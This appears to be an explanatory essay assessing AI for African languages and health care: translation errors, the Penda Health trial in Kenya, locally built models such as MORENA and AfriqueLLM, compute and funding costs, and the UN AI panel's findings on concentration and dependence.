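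The worst results come from languages that most tests leave out. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined AI translations into English from Dinka and from Kanuri, which is spoken around Lake Chad. The translations often contained invented content, and in medical conversations they were sometimes entirely made up. Gemini did better with Nigerian Fulfulde, but its translations were still unusable. Some of the models tested are already out of date, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so the best models can probably now do better than all these scores suggest.

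### The Tigrinya mistranslations

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) uses Tigrinya to show how dangerous machine translation errors can be. Machine translation turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes and intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides".

*Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025) evaluates Google Translate on 1,000 medical sentences, half translated into Tigrinya and half into Amharic. Native speakers judged whether each translation kept the original meaning and how much clinical risk it posed, and a physician who speaks both languages checked their ratings. The translations were inadequate for 47 per cent of sentences addressed to patients and 38.5 per cent of sentences giving general health information. In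 one translation, an instruction not to put weight on a limb became an instruction to do so. Another left out the name of the drug the patient had to take.

These percentages don't measure how often Google Translate makes such mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers chose sentences with many medical terms and looked for a wide range of errors. The patient instructions also came from a Boston hospital, so they contained American idioms and units that a clinic in Tigray might not use.

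The panel put the example in a passage about generative AI, but Nigatu and colleagues did not test a chatbot as a translator. Jue, a doctor at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, tested ChatGPT and Google Translate in a small experiment, and both made up words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali.

Nigatu and colleagues also tried two ways to adapt the system without retraining it. They had a language model simplify the English first, and they translated through Arabic, which is related to Amharic and Tigrinya. Simplifying cut the share of high-risk translations of patient instructions into Amharic by 3.6 percentage points, and going through Arabic cut it by 6.8 points for Tigrinya. But "antibiotics" still came out as "insecticide". Changing the input doesn't help if the model lacks the right word in the target language, which is a problem for people who hope to adapt foreign AI this way. The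 researchers suggest collecting translations of medical terms for developers to use in training.

### Safeguards and small models

AI companies train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and handle sensitive ones with care. These safeguards fail more often in low-resource languages than in English, according to the panel's preliminary report. This is probably because developers do most of their safety training and testing in English. The panel added that safeguards may miss local forms of misuse, such as mobile money scams in East Africa.

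Innocent questions can get dangerous answers too. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) compared medical answers from six models in English and Hausa. Among the five models that a clinic could run on its own machines, raters judged 5 per cent of the English answers and 38 per cent of the Hausa answers harmful. The sixth, a frontier model, gave no harmful answers in either language. Extra medical training did not help the smaller models. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, often answered in Swahili.

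A small open-weight model that a clinic in Kano downloads may give much worse advice in Hausa than a frontier model would, which weakens the case for open-weight models as protection against foreign suppliers. But the study included only one frontier model, and newer small models might do better than Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024.

### Whether the gap is closing

According to the panel's preliminary report, performance gaps between dominant and underrepresented languages "persist and are not narrowing". The report cites three works for this claim: two surveys of research on bias and a list of research questions about AI for the Global South. Judging by their titles, none tracks model performance over time.

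The following month *M-GATE* (2026) did make such a comparison and found that the gap in translation was narrowing. Across successive model releases, the average score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for high-resource ones, which cut the gap from 0.49 to 0.34. The best recent models reached about 0.74 in low-resource languages. Part of the narrowing occurred because high-resource scores had little room to rise, but the improvement in low-resource languages is large in itself.

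M-GATE's low-resource languages are not specifically African, but tests in African languages also show progress. GPT-5.2 averaged 57 on *AfriSUD*'s word-dependency task, compared with 46 for the older GPT-4o. In *AfriScience-MT*, Gemini's average translation score rose from 50 with version 1.5 to 55 with version 3.1.

Occhini and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language divides are "widening exponentially". They measure development effort, and they say that a model's presence on Hugging Face doesn't show that it works. A Nigerian who writes to ChatGPT in Igbo is using one general model, however few specialised ones exist. So general models can get better at Igbo even while their developers concentrate on English. Anna Korhonen, a member of Occhini's team, sits on the UN panel, whose report includes a map based on the team's language index.

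The panel's statement is right about effort, probably wrong about translation, and harder to judge for other abilities. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest English score and the largest gap between English and other languages. A new model can therefore be more useful to Hausa speakers than the old one and still leave them further behind English speakers.

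### Cultural bias

Cultural bias means treating one society's habits, facts or values as the norm, and it can appear in any language, including English. For example, a model can write perfect Swahili and still answer as if its user lived in the United States.

Some of the best African evidence comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its staff use AI Consult, a tool that sends a patient's notes, without the name, to a language model and returns advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when the tool ran on GPT-4o. In one case, the model flagged a blood oxygen level of 95 per cent as abnormal, although lower readings are normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. In another, it interpreted "FGC", a clinician's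 abbreviation of "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". That looks like a stereotype about Africa, though it may just have been a bad guess at an unfamiliar abbreviation.

The physicians found only seven responses that did not suit the patient's culture, circumstances or resources, and 99 per cent of responses matched local clinical guidelines. This is good evidence that a model trained mainly on Western data can give advice that suits a Kenyan clinic. It is much weaker evidence of how well such a model handles subjects such as family life or history, where countries differ more than they do in treating a chest infection.

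Health messages have to persuade people as well as inform them. Researchers who studied AI-written messages for Kenya and Nigeria found that nearly all the messages they analysed treated people as passive recipients of expert knowledge, according to Gavi's *Vaccines and motherhood*. Both approaches they compared had this fault, so AI may have reproduced an old problem in public health campaigns.

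Researchers can separate bias from language failure by asking a model the same medical question in English and in Hausa. If only the Hausa answer is wrong, the problem is language. If both answers recommend a drug that Nigerian clinics don't stock, the problem is bias, because the advice suits a different country. Only a field trial can show whether patients end up better off, because a nurse may catch bad advice or ignore good advice.

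### The trial in Kenya

Evidence from the field is scarce. In allAfrica's *AI Chatbots Can Boost Public Health in Africa*, researchers describe their review of 54 studies of language AI in African public health. Only two studies showed a measurable improvement, such as better mood or greater willingness to be vaccinated. Most project teams stopped after developing the technology and publishing a paper.

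In the first version of Penda's AI Consult, clinicians pressed a button and picked one of four prompts, such as a request for a full review or a treatment plan, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. They used it in 47 per cent of consultations between July and September 2024. By September, usage was 81 per cent at one clinic and 41 per cent at another, although all the clinics had the same software.

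In the safety review, physicians judged that 7.8 per cent of the tool's responses contained harmful advice, and clinicians carried at least some of it into their final notes in 67 cases. In 118 cases the tool helped to remove or reduce a risk in the clinician's original notes. The original notes, written before the AI had any influence, raised safety concerns in 37 per cent of records, so care without the tool was not very safe. Follow-up found that no patient had come to harm from the AI's advice.

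Penda audited 100 cases and decided that the tool needed to step in at important moments without overwhelming staff with alerts, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). In January 2025, Penda introduced a new version that gave advice automatically as clinicians wrote their notes.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at all 16 clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They assigned 52 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with the AI and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

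Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. These raw figures are misleading because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. For every 1,000 patients, that means between 13 fewer failures and one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial doesn't show whether there is a small one.

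The AI improved clinicians' notes. In a sample of 2,000 consultations, the odds that a clinician recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74 per cent higher with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71 per cent higher. But the researchers found no difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly. They found no sign that the AI had harmed anyone, though the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

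The model cost about four cents per patient. It would still cost under ten cents if staff worked in a language that needed as many tokens as Yoruba, compared with the average of $3.71 that patients in the AI group spent on antibiotics. For a clinic like Penda's, the quality of the answers in Yoruba would matter far more than the price.

The panel's preliminary report describes studies in Kenya as having "demonstrated improved outcomes" from AI support. That is too strong if "outcomes" means patients' health. The trial came out on 26 June, only five days before the report, but its last listed author, Bilal Mateen, is on the panel.

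### What the model, the clinic and the staff contributed

The trial compared Penda's complete system with no AI, so it can't isolate the foreign model's contribution. Penda had invested in digital records for years, and had tested and redesigned an earlier version of the tool. A health ministry that bought access to the same model without this preparation could not count on the same results. The tool works in English, so the trial also didn't test how well the model would do in Swahili.

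How clinicians used the tool may have limited its benefit more than the model's quality did. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated 92 per cent of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of cases and partly in 57 per cent. The experts judged that 72 per cent of clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. More training or a better way of presenting the advice might therefore have helped more than a better model.

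One comparison suggests that AI can work better when it suits local conditions. In the panel's preliminary report, an assistant in a country's national health app was 93 per cent accurate in assessing patients, compared with 85 per cent for a similar foreign product. The panel names neither the country nor the products, so the comparison may not involve Africa.

### Rwanda and Nigeria

Rwanda is a better test of language, because its community health workers often have little clinical training and many patients speak only Kinyarwanda. The panel reported that workers responded well to an AI tool that translates to and from Kinyarwanda, but their response doesn't show whether patients recovered faster.

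*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to record and transcribe consultations in two Rwandan districts and assess whether a language model could help health workers decide on treatment and referrals. This observational study could show whether the model would have given good advice, but the Kenyan trial suggests that good advice may not change what happens to patients.

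The World Bank tested AI tutoring in a randomised trial in Benin City, Nigeria, in 2024. Secondary-school pupils used Microsoft Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, to practise English after school for six weeks. Pupils who were offered a place scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on the final test, enough to move an average pupil to about the 62nd percentile. The test also covered computer skills and knowledge of AI, and the gain in English alone was smaller.

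Teachers supervised the Nigerian sessions, and the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the teachers or the extra study time. A fairer test of the AI would have given the comparison group the same amount of time with a teacher but no chatbot.

A trial in Türkiye, which the panel describes, shows how much a tutor's design can matter. Nearly 1,000 pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints and guided them through the steps, or without AI. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48 per cent and the guided version by 127 per cent, compared with having no AI. On a later test, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had never had AI, while the guided version largely avoided this harm. The trials in Kenya and Nigeria each tested only one version of their tool, so they can't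 show whether a different design would have helped more.

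## Whether African countries can build their own AI

Dieng wants African countries to counter digital colonisation by working together on their own AI systems. Some African teams have already built speech recognition for more than two dozen languages, and a small language model that predicts text in African languages better than larger foreign models do, at computing costs a university could afford. A frontier model would cost thousands of times more, and nobody in Africa has trained one.

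### Four levels of local AI

"Own AI" can mean at least four things, roughly in order of cost:

1. A task-specific system does one defined job, such as turning spoken Twi into text.
2. An adapted open-weight model is a general model that a foreign company trained and released, and that a local team has trained further on African text.
3. A regional language model starts from random weights, and its makers choose the languages, the data and the tokeniser.
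4. A frontier model competes with the best general models in the world.

A team that adapts Google's Gemma can improve its Hausa but must accept most of Google's earlier decisions. A team that trains a model from scratch can first design a tokeniser that suits Hausa. Only a frontier model would replace the most capable products that Africans now buy from abroad.

### Chips, electricity and researchers

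Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but less than 1 per cent of data centres worldwide, according to a UN Economic Commission for Africa report summarised in DigiconAsia's *Africa risks missing AI benefits without urgent infrastructure upgrades* (2026). The commission says that keeping African data overseas raises costs, slows transmission and creates security risks.

Counting data centres is a crude measure, because one might be a room in a bank and another a campus with 100,000 AI chips. In the research group Epoch AI's 2025 data on large AI clusters, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power, China 15 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent. The data cover only a minority of the world's clusters, so the shares are approximate, but Africa's must be tiny.

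The commission also blames weak power grids, which are a much bigger obstacle for large AI clusters than for small ones. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many AI developers used in 2024 and 2025, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. A cluster of 3,000 chips would need about 4 megawatts, which a large solar or geothermal plant could easily supply. Frontier developers now use clusters of 100,000 chips or more. At 100,000 H100s, a cluster would need 140 megawatts, or about 6 per cent of Kenya's peak demand in early 2025.

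AI researchers are harder to count than data centres, but Ndiaye, the Senegalese expert who warned of a new colonisation, said most African AI experts work outside the continent, as Dieng does. The African Union's *Stratégie Continentale sur l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2024) urges governments to attract and keep such people. Higher salaries would help, but a researcher who needs 64 advanced chips for an experiment will also move to a place where they are available.

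### Speech recognition from Khaya AI

In *DONDO* (2026), Azunre, Ibrahim and colleagues describe a good example of task-specific AI. Their company, Khaya AI, released 26 speech-recognition models covering 27 language varieties in Ghana, Sierra Leone, Nigeria, Senegal, Kenya and Zimbabwe. They conservatively estimate that about 100 million people speak these languages as a mother tongue. The licence lets others use the models freely.

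The team started with W2v-BERT 2.0, a Meta model that had already learned general patterns of speech from a huge number of untranscribed recordings, so they only had to train it to match the sounds of each language to written words. For the multilingual models, they began with a high learning rate, so that each batch of examples changed the weights a lot, then lowered it to let the weights stabilise. In several cases these models beat strong models trained on one language. The team also added a marker at the start of each recording so that a single model could switch between languages.

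Most of the recordings were of people reading religious texts, which have clear licences and consistent spelling. This was a sensible way around the shortage of transcribed speech, but reading scripture aloud sounds quite different from talking, especially on the phone or in a noisy market, so the models may do worse in ordinary conversation.

As with any open-weight model, Khaya AI can keep what it has downloaded but depends on Meta for a better version.

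### AfriqueLLM

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AfriqueLLM*, adapted several open-weight models from Google, Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba to 20 African languages. They continued the original training with about 26 billion tokens of new material, on a cluster with up to 64 H100s. For Google's Gemma 3, average scores in African languages changed as follows:

| Test | Gemma 3 4B, before | After | Gemma 3 12B, before | After |
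|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 36.0 | 63.2 | 52.5 | 66.2 |
| Mathematics | 9.3 | 14.8 | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| General knowledge | 33.6 | 35.9 | 48.2 | 48.5 |

The models are named for their number of parameters, 4 billion and 12 billion. Adaptation greatly improved translation, and the adapted smaller model outperformed the unadapted larger one. Scores on the general knowledge test barely changed, probably because the available African text covers few of the subjects tested.

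Training the larger model on African text alone made it slightly worse at mathematics and cut its knowledge score from 48.2 to 46.7. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model had already learned. Yu and colleagues largely prevented it by adding computer code and mathematics to the training data. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translate English documents into 17 African languages, so an American model produced some of the African-language training data.

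Results are less consistent on *AfrIFact*, the test of health claims on which GPT-5.2 averaged 78 to 79 in African languages when given evidence. The adapted version of Alibaba's Qwen, which a university can run itself, came close to GPT-5.2 with an average of 77 when given a few worked examples. Without examples it averaged 34, and its score was identical in six of the 11 languages tested, which suggests it was giving the same answer every time. The adapted 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored 36 to 38, while Google's own version in *AfrIFact* scored 49 to 52.

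Yu and colleagues released their models without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, while Google's version of Gemma had received it. These results therefore don't show that adaptation damaged Gemma's command of African languages. An African team that wanted a usable chatbot would have to add instruction tuning. It would also have to cover the languages its users speak. Even with examples, the adapted Qwen scored only 55 in Wolof and 58 in Twi, which were not among the 20 languages covered.

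AfriqueLLM is also only partly African. Its authors work at institutions in Canada and Germany and at Microsoft's AI for Good Lab. David Adelani, the Nigerian computer scientist who helped lead the work, is in Montreal. An African university can download the models and continue the work, but most of the experience gained in making them is outside Africa.

### MORENA

Chido Dzinotyiwei and Isheanesu Misi founded the South African start-up Vambo AI in 2023. It trained MORENA, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from scratch on 12 African languages plus English and French. Misi called it the largest open African model of its kind, more than three times the size of the next, according to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026). *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) describes an open model and collection of text that South African researchers have released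 for their country's languages.

MORENA took about 22,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, at an estimated cost of $40,000, according to 葉's *非洲本土AI模型MORENA問世 擊敗科技巨頭展現成本效益* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of Udinmwen's *A homegrown African AI model is beating bigger rivals* (2026). That is about $1.82 an hour, a normal price for renting an older chip. The $40,000 estimate leaves out salaries and the cost of collecting text.

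Vambo AI's main test measured bits per byte, the average number of bits a model would need to encode each byte of a text. A model that predicts the next word well needs fewer bits, so lower scores are better. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split words differently. MORENA scored 1.408, ahead of 25 other models, including some from Google, Meta and Alibaba. It beat a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model that needs about 11 times as much computation. For the same African text, Gemma 3 needed about 1.4 times as many tokens as MORENA, and Llama 3.2 about 1.5 times as many.

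This is an impressive result for $40,000, but the test measures only how well a model predicts text. A model can predict Shona text well and still give bad medical advice. The best-known models MORENA was tested against were fairly small open-weight ones, so its win doesn't show whether it can compete with the strongest chatbots.

*Lugha-Llama* (2025), which adapted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using a mixture of African text and English educational material, is a fairer comparison. MORENA predicted text better in eight of 12 languages. Its chat version, with about a fifth of the parameters, also did better in the five languages that both models cover. For some uses, a small model built for African languages can outperform a larger one adapted to them later. Vambo AI recommends that users train MORENA further for their own purposes.

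The company has also made smaller versions, including one for tasks such as speech recognition and phone keyboards. Another runs on a laptop without an internet connection or a specialised chip. A clinic with unreliable power might value that more than a high test score. It would need to check the model's advice first, though, because small models have given many harmful medical answers in Hausa.

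### The shortage of text

MORENA's computing budget was large compared with the amount of text available in its African languages. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, 22,000 hours could train a model of MORENA's size on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Yu and colleagues found only about 11 billion tokens in ten of its 12 African languages, nearly half of them in Afrikaans. Vambo AI may have found more text or spent some of the hours on experiments, but it seems unlikely to have used that much computing power without repeating text many times or relying heavily on English and French.

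Yu and colleagues had about 19 billion tokens across their 20 African languages before repeating any text. Tswana and Oromo had fewer than 100 million each. *ALIA-40b Model Card* describes a model from Spain trained from scratch on about 500 times as much text, 9.37 trillion tokens in 35 European languages and computer code. A pan-African model of the same kind would therefore run short of text even if someone paid for all the chips.

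Only 38 per cent of Africans used the internet in 2024, according to Camara's *Inclusion, données, expertises*. If more went online, they would eventually produce more text. But many African languages are mainly spoken, and people who are online often write in English, French or Arabic. Teams that want data sooner have to pay for recordings, transcripts and translations.

### Masakhane and African Next Voices

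Masakhane, a community of researchers that began in 2019, has done much of this work. Its name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu. In 2020 its members published translation benchmarks for more than 30 African languages, and many contributors had no formal training in the field. Speakers of a language could gather sentences, train a small model with shared code and judge the output themselves.

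In 2022, a Masakhane project collected a few thousand translated news sentences in each of 16 African languages. The researchers found that the most effective way to add a language was to train large existing models further on these sentences. Those models came from companies such as Google and Meta, and much of the money was also foreign. The project had support from the Lacuna Fund, which was set up by the Rockefeller Foundation, Canada's IDRC and Google's charitable arm. Google later announced a $3 million grant for Masakhane.

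African Next Voices, the Gates-funded speech project, is bigger, with 9,000 hours of recordings, an average of 500 per language. OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper, its speech-recognition system, on 680,000 hours, so 9,000 is far too little to build such a system from scratch. But it is a lot for a team like Khaya AI's, which starts from a model already trained on speech in general.

Foreign donors are paying for similar work elsewhere. The World Bank, with Gates Foundation support, has started a project in Malawi to bring Chichewa into AI models (Whitehead, 2026, *World Bank and Gates Foundation Launch Initiative to Bring Chichewa Into AI*). Yu and colleagues found just 230 million tokens in the language, which they list as Nyanja, its other name.

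This money makes African projects less independent because a donor can decide which languages come first and whether to fund a second round. But the donor can't take back recordings that Kenyan researchers already have under an open licence. According to CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI*, researchers also need better tests and better evidence on how much investment it takes to improve a model. A donor who wants a launch to announce may be less keen to pay for those.

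Open recordings also help Google and OpenAI, which have far more chips for training models on them. African speakers would get better foreign products, which many would welcome. But African start-ups would lose one of their few advantages unless the licence charged foreign companies, as the Esethu licence does.

### What adapting and frontier training cost

VESSL AI, a cloud-computing company, published what it cost to continue training a 35-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens. The run used eight H100 GPUs for just under 20 hours, at $19.12 an hour for all eight, which came to about $378. At that rate, training on AfriqueLLM's 26 billion tokens would cost about $9,800.

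That cost estimate may be too low, because VESSL AI's model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, while the largest AfriqueLLM model uses all 14 billion. If the cost rose in proportion, it would be about $46,000. For comparison, Meta reported using 30.84 million H100 GPU hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, one of the best models of mid-2024.

| | Adapting an open-weight model | Training Llama 3.1 405B |
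|---|---|---|
| Training data | 26 billion tokens | More than 15 trillion tokens |
| H100 hours | 4,100 to 19,000 | 30.84 million |
| Cost at $2.39 per chip-hour | $9,800 to $46,000 | $74 million |

The frontier model of 2024 therefore cost between about 1,600 and 7,500 times as much to train as the adapted one. Both training costs cover only a single successful run and exclude staff, data and failed experiments. African teams could adapt Llama or Gemma this cheaply only because Meta and Google had already spent millions on them. The gap has probably widened since. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training frontier models was growing 2.4-fold each year.

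MORENA's $40,000 cost falls within the range for adaptation, so training from scratch isn't always more expensive. MORENA was cheap to train because it is small. By the same rule of thumb, computing for a model like ALIA-40b would cost about $4 million at VESSL AI's price.

Real projects cost more than the rule suggests. Arcee, a small American company, trained a 400-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens, according to its *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). The company said it spent about $20 million on that model and three smaller ones, including salaries and data. A group of African governments could afford that, and would get a capable model, though not one of the world's best. The model would still have very little African text to learn from.

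### Pooling money and models

The African Union has a plan for the kind of cooperation Dieng wants, a continental AI strategy that its ministers adopted in Accra in July 2024. The strategy aims to benefit from AI, reduce its risks, build capacity, encourage cooperation and raise investment. Its 15 areas for action include better datasets, shared high-performance computing and research partnerships.

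The strategy calls for the African Union's Commission to write a five-year implementation plan and find new ways to pay for AI. It also calls for member states to make AI a national priority, and for foreign donors to help with data, computing and skills. These proposals are reasonable, but the African Union can't make its members spend money on them.

The biggest pledge came in April 2025, when a summit in Kigali resolved to create a $60 billion Africa AI fund. If fully funded, it could pay for hundreds of training runs like Llama's. But three months later, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) warned that several recent announcements had not clearly identified where the money would come from. In November 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised $1 billion for AI projects in Africa. That money has a firmer source,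 but it comes from outside the continent. Figures for actual spending are much harder to find than pledges.

The Economic Commission for Africa suggests that governments borrow more, collect more tax and draw on pension and sovereign wealth funds. DigiconAsia repeats an estimate that AI could add $2.9 trillion to $4.8 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030. The continent's annual output is only about $3 trillion, so governments shouldn't rely on that forecast to justify borrowing.

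In a 2025 report, the UN Secretary-General proposed a Global Fund for AI, with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. The report sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" (tier 0) to "AI developers" (tier 4). The fund would mainly help countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. To reach tier 1, they would need basic computing power, data, skills, a national strategy and the ability to reuse models that others have trained. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

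If the fund shared its money equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, each would get between $11 million and $33 million. That would pay for a good national centre and many adapted models. It would not pay for a frontier model, and the proposal contains no claim that it would.

Contributions to the AI fund would be voluntary. One option is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions, which would raise $100 million to $500 million for every $1 trillion in transactions. The United Nations compares this to the charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. That is about $130 million a year, so at the same pace the AI fund would take nearly eight years to reach even $1 billion. Unlike the technology companies, airlines had to collect the charge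 in countries that adopted it.

Other options include bonds, which would let the fund spend donors' future payments now, and cancelling debts if the borrower invests the same amount in AI. Debt relief would appeal to African governments with large interest bills, but it would also give creditors some influence over what those governments build.

African countries may find it easier to share models than to pool money. In July 2026 the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, and the governments of Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo launched ATLAS Umoja AI (Whitehead, 2026, *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI*). They want to extend Nigeria's approach to language models across the continent. Hausa is spoken in several West African countries and Swahili in several East African ones, so it makes sense for neighbours to pay once for the recordings and tests they all need.

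Nigeria's own model, N-ATLaS, is adapted from Meta's Llama 3. That makes the project more affordable, but five governments may therefore be cooperating on a system built on a Californian company's model. They would be less dependent on Meta if they could move their data and tests to another base model, as Yu and colleagues did when they tried models from three companies.

### Who controls a local data centre

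Building data centres in Africa would ease the shortage of computing power, but many data centre owners and nearly all AI chip suppliers are foreign. In May 2024, for example, Microsoft and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a $1 billion investment package for Kenya that included a geothermal-powered data centre. Critics can fairly object that under a plan like this, Kenya would still depend on foreign companies even though the data centre was on its soil.

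When a data centre is local, data travel a shorter distance, the host country can tax the business, and its courts and regulators can reach the building. But the owner still decides who may use the chips and at what price. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, may also require an American company to give American authorities data it controls abroad. A health ministry that moved its records from Virginia to a Microsoft data centre in Kenya would not necessarily put them beyond the reach of American courts.

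Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, offers an alternative with more African control. It has agreed to give Vambo AI access to its "AI Factory" to train and run open-source models, according to Mobile Europe's *Cassava announces another MoU*. Cassava planned to start with 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa. If those chips matched H100s and the work divided perfectly between them, they could do all the computing for an AfriqueLLM model in 1.5 to 6.5 hours, and for Llama 3.1 405B in 14 months.

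Cassava still depends on Nvidia, but less than a customer depends on a foreign cloud service. If Nvidia stopped selling to Cassava, the chips already in South Africa would keep working for years, though they would gradually become outdated and harder to repair. Cassava would have time to find another supplier, perhaps a Chinese one.

The US government could also limit chip sales. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have capped most African countries at roughly 50,000 advanced chips each over about three years, with some exemptions. It withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply. That cap would have ruled out a frontier cluster but allowed more than 16 clusters the size of Cassava's in each country.

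## What the panel has since said about the Global South

By late November 2026 the panel had published its preliminary report and two thematic briefs. Its members broadly agree with Dieng that a few firms control AI and that those firms' models favour English-speaking countries. But in July the panel made no finding on what labellers earn or on whether companies should pay for African data, the two complaints behind her charge of digital colonisation. The published summaries of its November brief mention neither issue.

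| Dieng's claim | What the panel has published |
|---|---|
| A few firms control AI | Agrees, with figures for chips, cloud computing and models |
| Models learn mainly from Western material | Agrees that they embed English-speaking and Northern assumptions |
| Models become repetitive | Names cultural homogenisation as a risk |
| Africa depends on imported AI | Agrees that reliance on foreign systems can cost a country "practical control" |
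| Labellers earn little and lack legal protection | No finding in July, when it listed annotation among the evidence gaps |
| Companies use African data without paying | No finding in July, when it treated data collection mainly as a privacy issue |
| Africa needs local AI and should cooperate to build it | Partly agrees: local systems are one of several routes, and countries may have to pool resources |
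| This is a form of colonisation | Avoided the word in July |

### Concentration and bias

In its preliminary report, which the United Nations published on 1 July, the panel quantified Dieng's claim about a few firms. At several steps in the supply chain, one company has at least 80 per cent of the world market. ASML in Europe makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in East Asia manufactures the leading chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs the ones for AI. The three largest cloud providers have more than 60 per cent of their market, and so do the three largest companies that sell access to general-purpose models. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13.

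These figures are better evidence for a claim about firms than for a claim that one region rules the rest. American companies can't get advanced AI chips without European machines and Asian factories, so the leading countries depend on each other too. Some African countries export minerals that electronics makers use, which might give them leverage too, but the panel described the politics of those supply chains as "underexamined".

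Where few suppliers compete, they can charge rents, or prices above those of a competitive market. The panel wrote that even firms outside the AI industry have to pay these rents. For instance, a Kenyan bank that uses a chatbot pays part of the profit margin on the chips that run it. This is the closest the panel came to Dieng's complaint that Africa buys back the finished product, although European banks pay the same margin.

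The panel used stronger language about bias, saying that AI systems embed "primarily English-speaking and global North cultural assumptions", which can marginalise most of the world's people. It also repeated an estimate by Occhini and colleagues that AI developers do not yet serve more than 1,000 languages that already have the social, digital and data foundations they need. If that is right, these languages mainly lack investment, which governments and donors can supply.

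In its report, the panel describes Dieng's worry about repetition as a risk that training models on the same consolidated datasets will make knowledge and culture more uniform. The panel gave no measurement of this, and the report's 386 references do not include the Vendi Score.

### Dependence on foreign systems

According to the preliminary report, a country whose models, cloud services and data come from abroad can have plenty of AI to use and still lose "practical control" over standards, safeguards and how well the AI suits local needs. Suppose Senegal's schools adopted an American chatbot. The company would decide what counted as a good answer, which questions the chatbot refused and whether the next version worked in Wolof. The education ministry could complain or cancel, but it couldn't change any of these things itself.

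This is closer to Ndiaye's idea of colonisation, which is about control, than to Dieng's, which is about how companies treat African workers and data. The panel agreed with Dieng's criticism of dependence on imported AI, but Dieng does not count that dependence as digital colonisation.

The panel presented dependence as a problem for rich countries as well as poor ones. It said that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and that most UN member states depend on systems they cannot "build, inspect, audit or fully adapt". Germany and Senegal share this problem, though Germany has far more money to address it.

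One of the panel's figures on exclusion is misleading. Citing the UN's trade and development body, the panel wrote that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, are not engaged in major discussions of AI governance. The number matches the 2024 count of countries that had joined none of seven initiatives outside the UN, but a country can take part in discussions without joining an initiative. In February, 121 states voted or abstained on the panel's appointment. Only 75 of the UN's 193 members are outside the 118, so at least 46 of the 118 took part.

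The panel listed several ways to reduce dependence. Governments could attract private investment in local data centres, train and keep researchers, and set up national or regional AI safety institutes. The panel said open-weight models have a "sovereignty advantage" because sensitive data can stay in the country and the developer cannot revoke access. Companies could offer local developers cheaper access to their models and computing credits. Because AI now takes so much money, energy and talent, countries may also need to form coalitions, and the panel said the proposed Global Fund for AI may help. The coalition idea is close to Dieng's call for African cooperation, although the panel did not limit it to one continent.

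*UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that such remedies could make dependence worse. If large technology firms contribute chips, models and training to the fund, the countries it helps will build on those firms' products. McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada, credits the panel with addressing the economics of AI more directly than earlier UN documents did. But he says it treats countries' exclusion from the AI economy as the problem, and recommends nothing that would redistribute control over chips, data or models.

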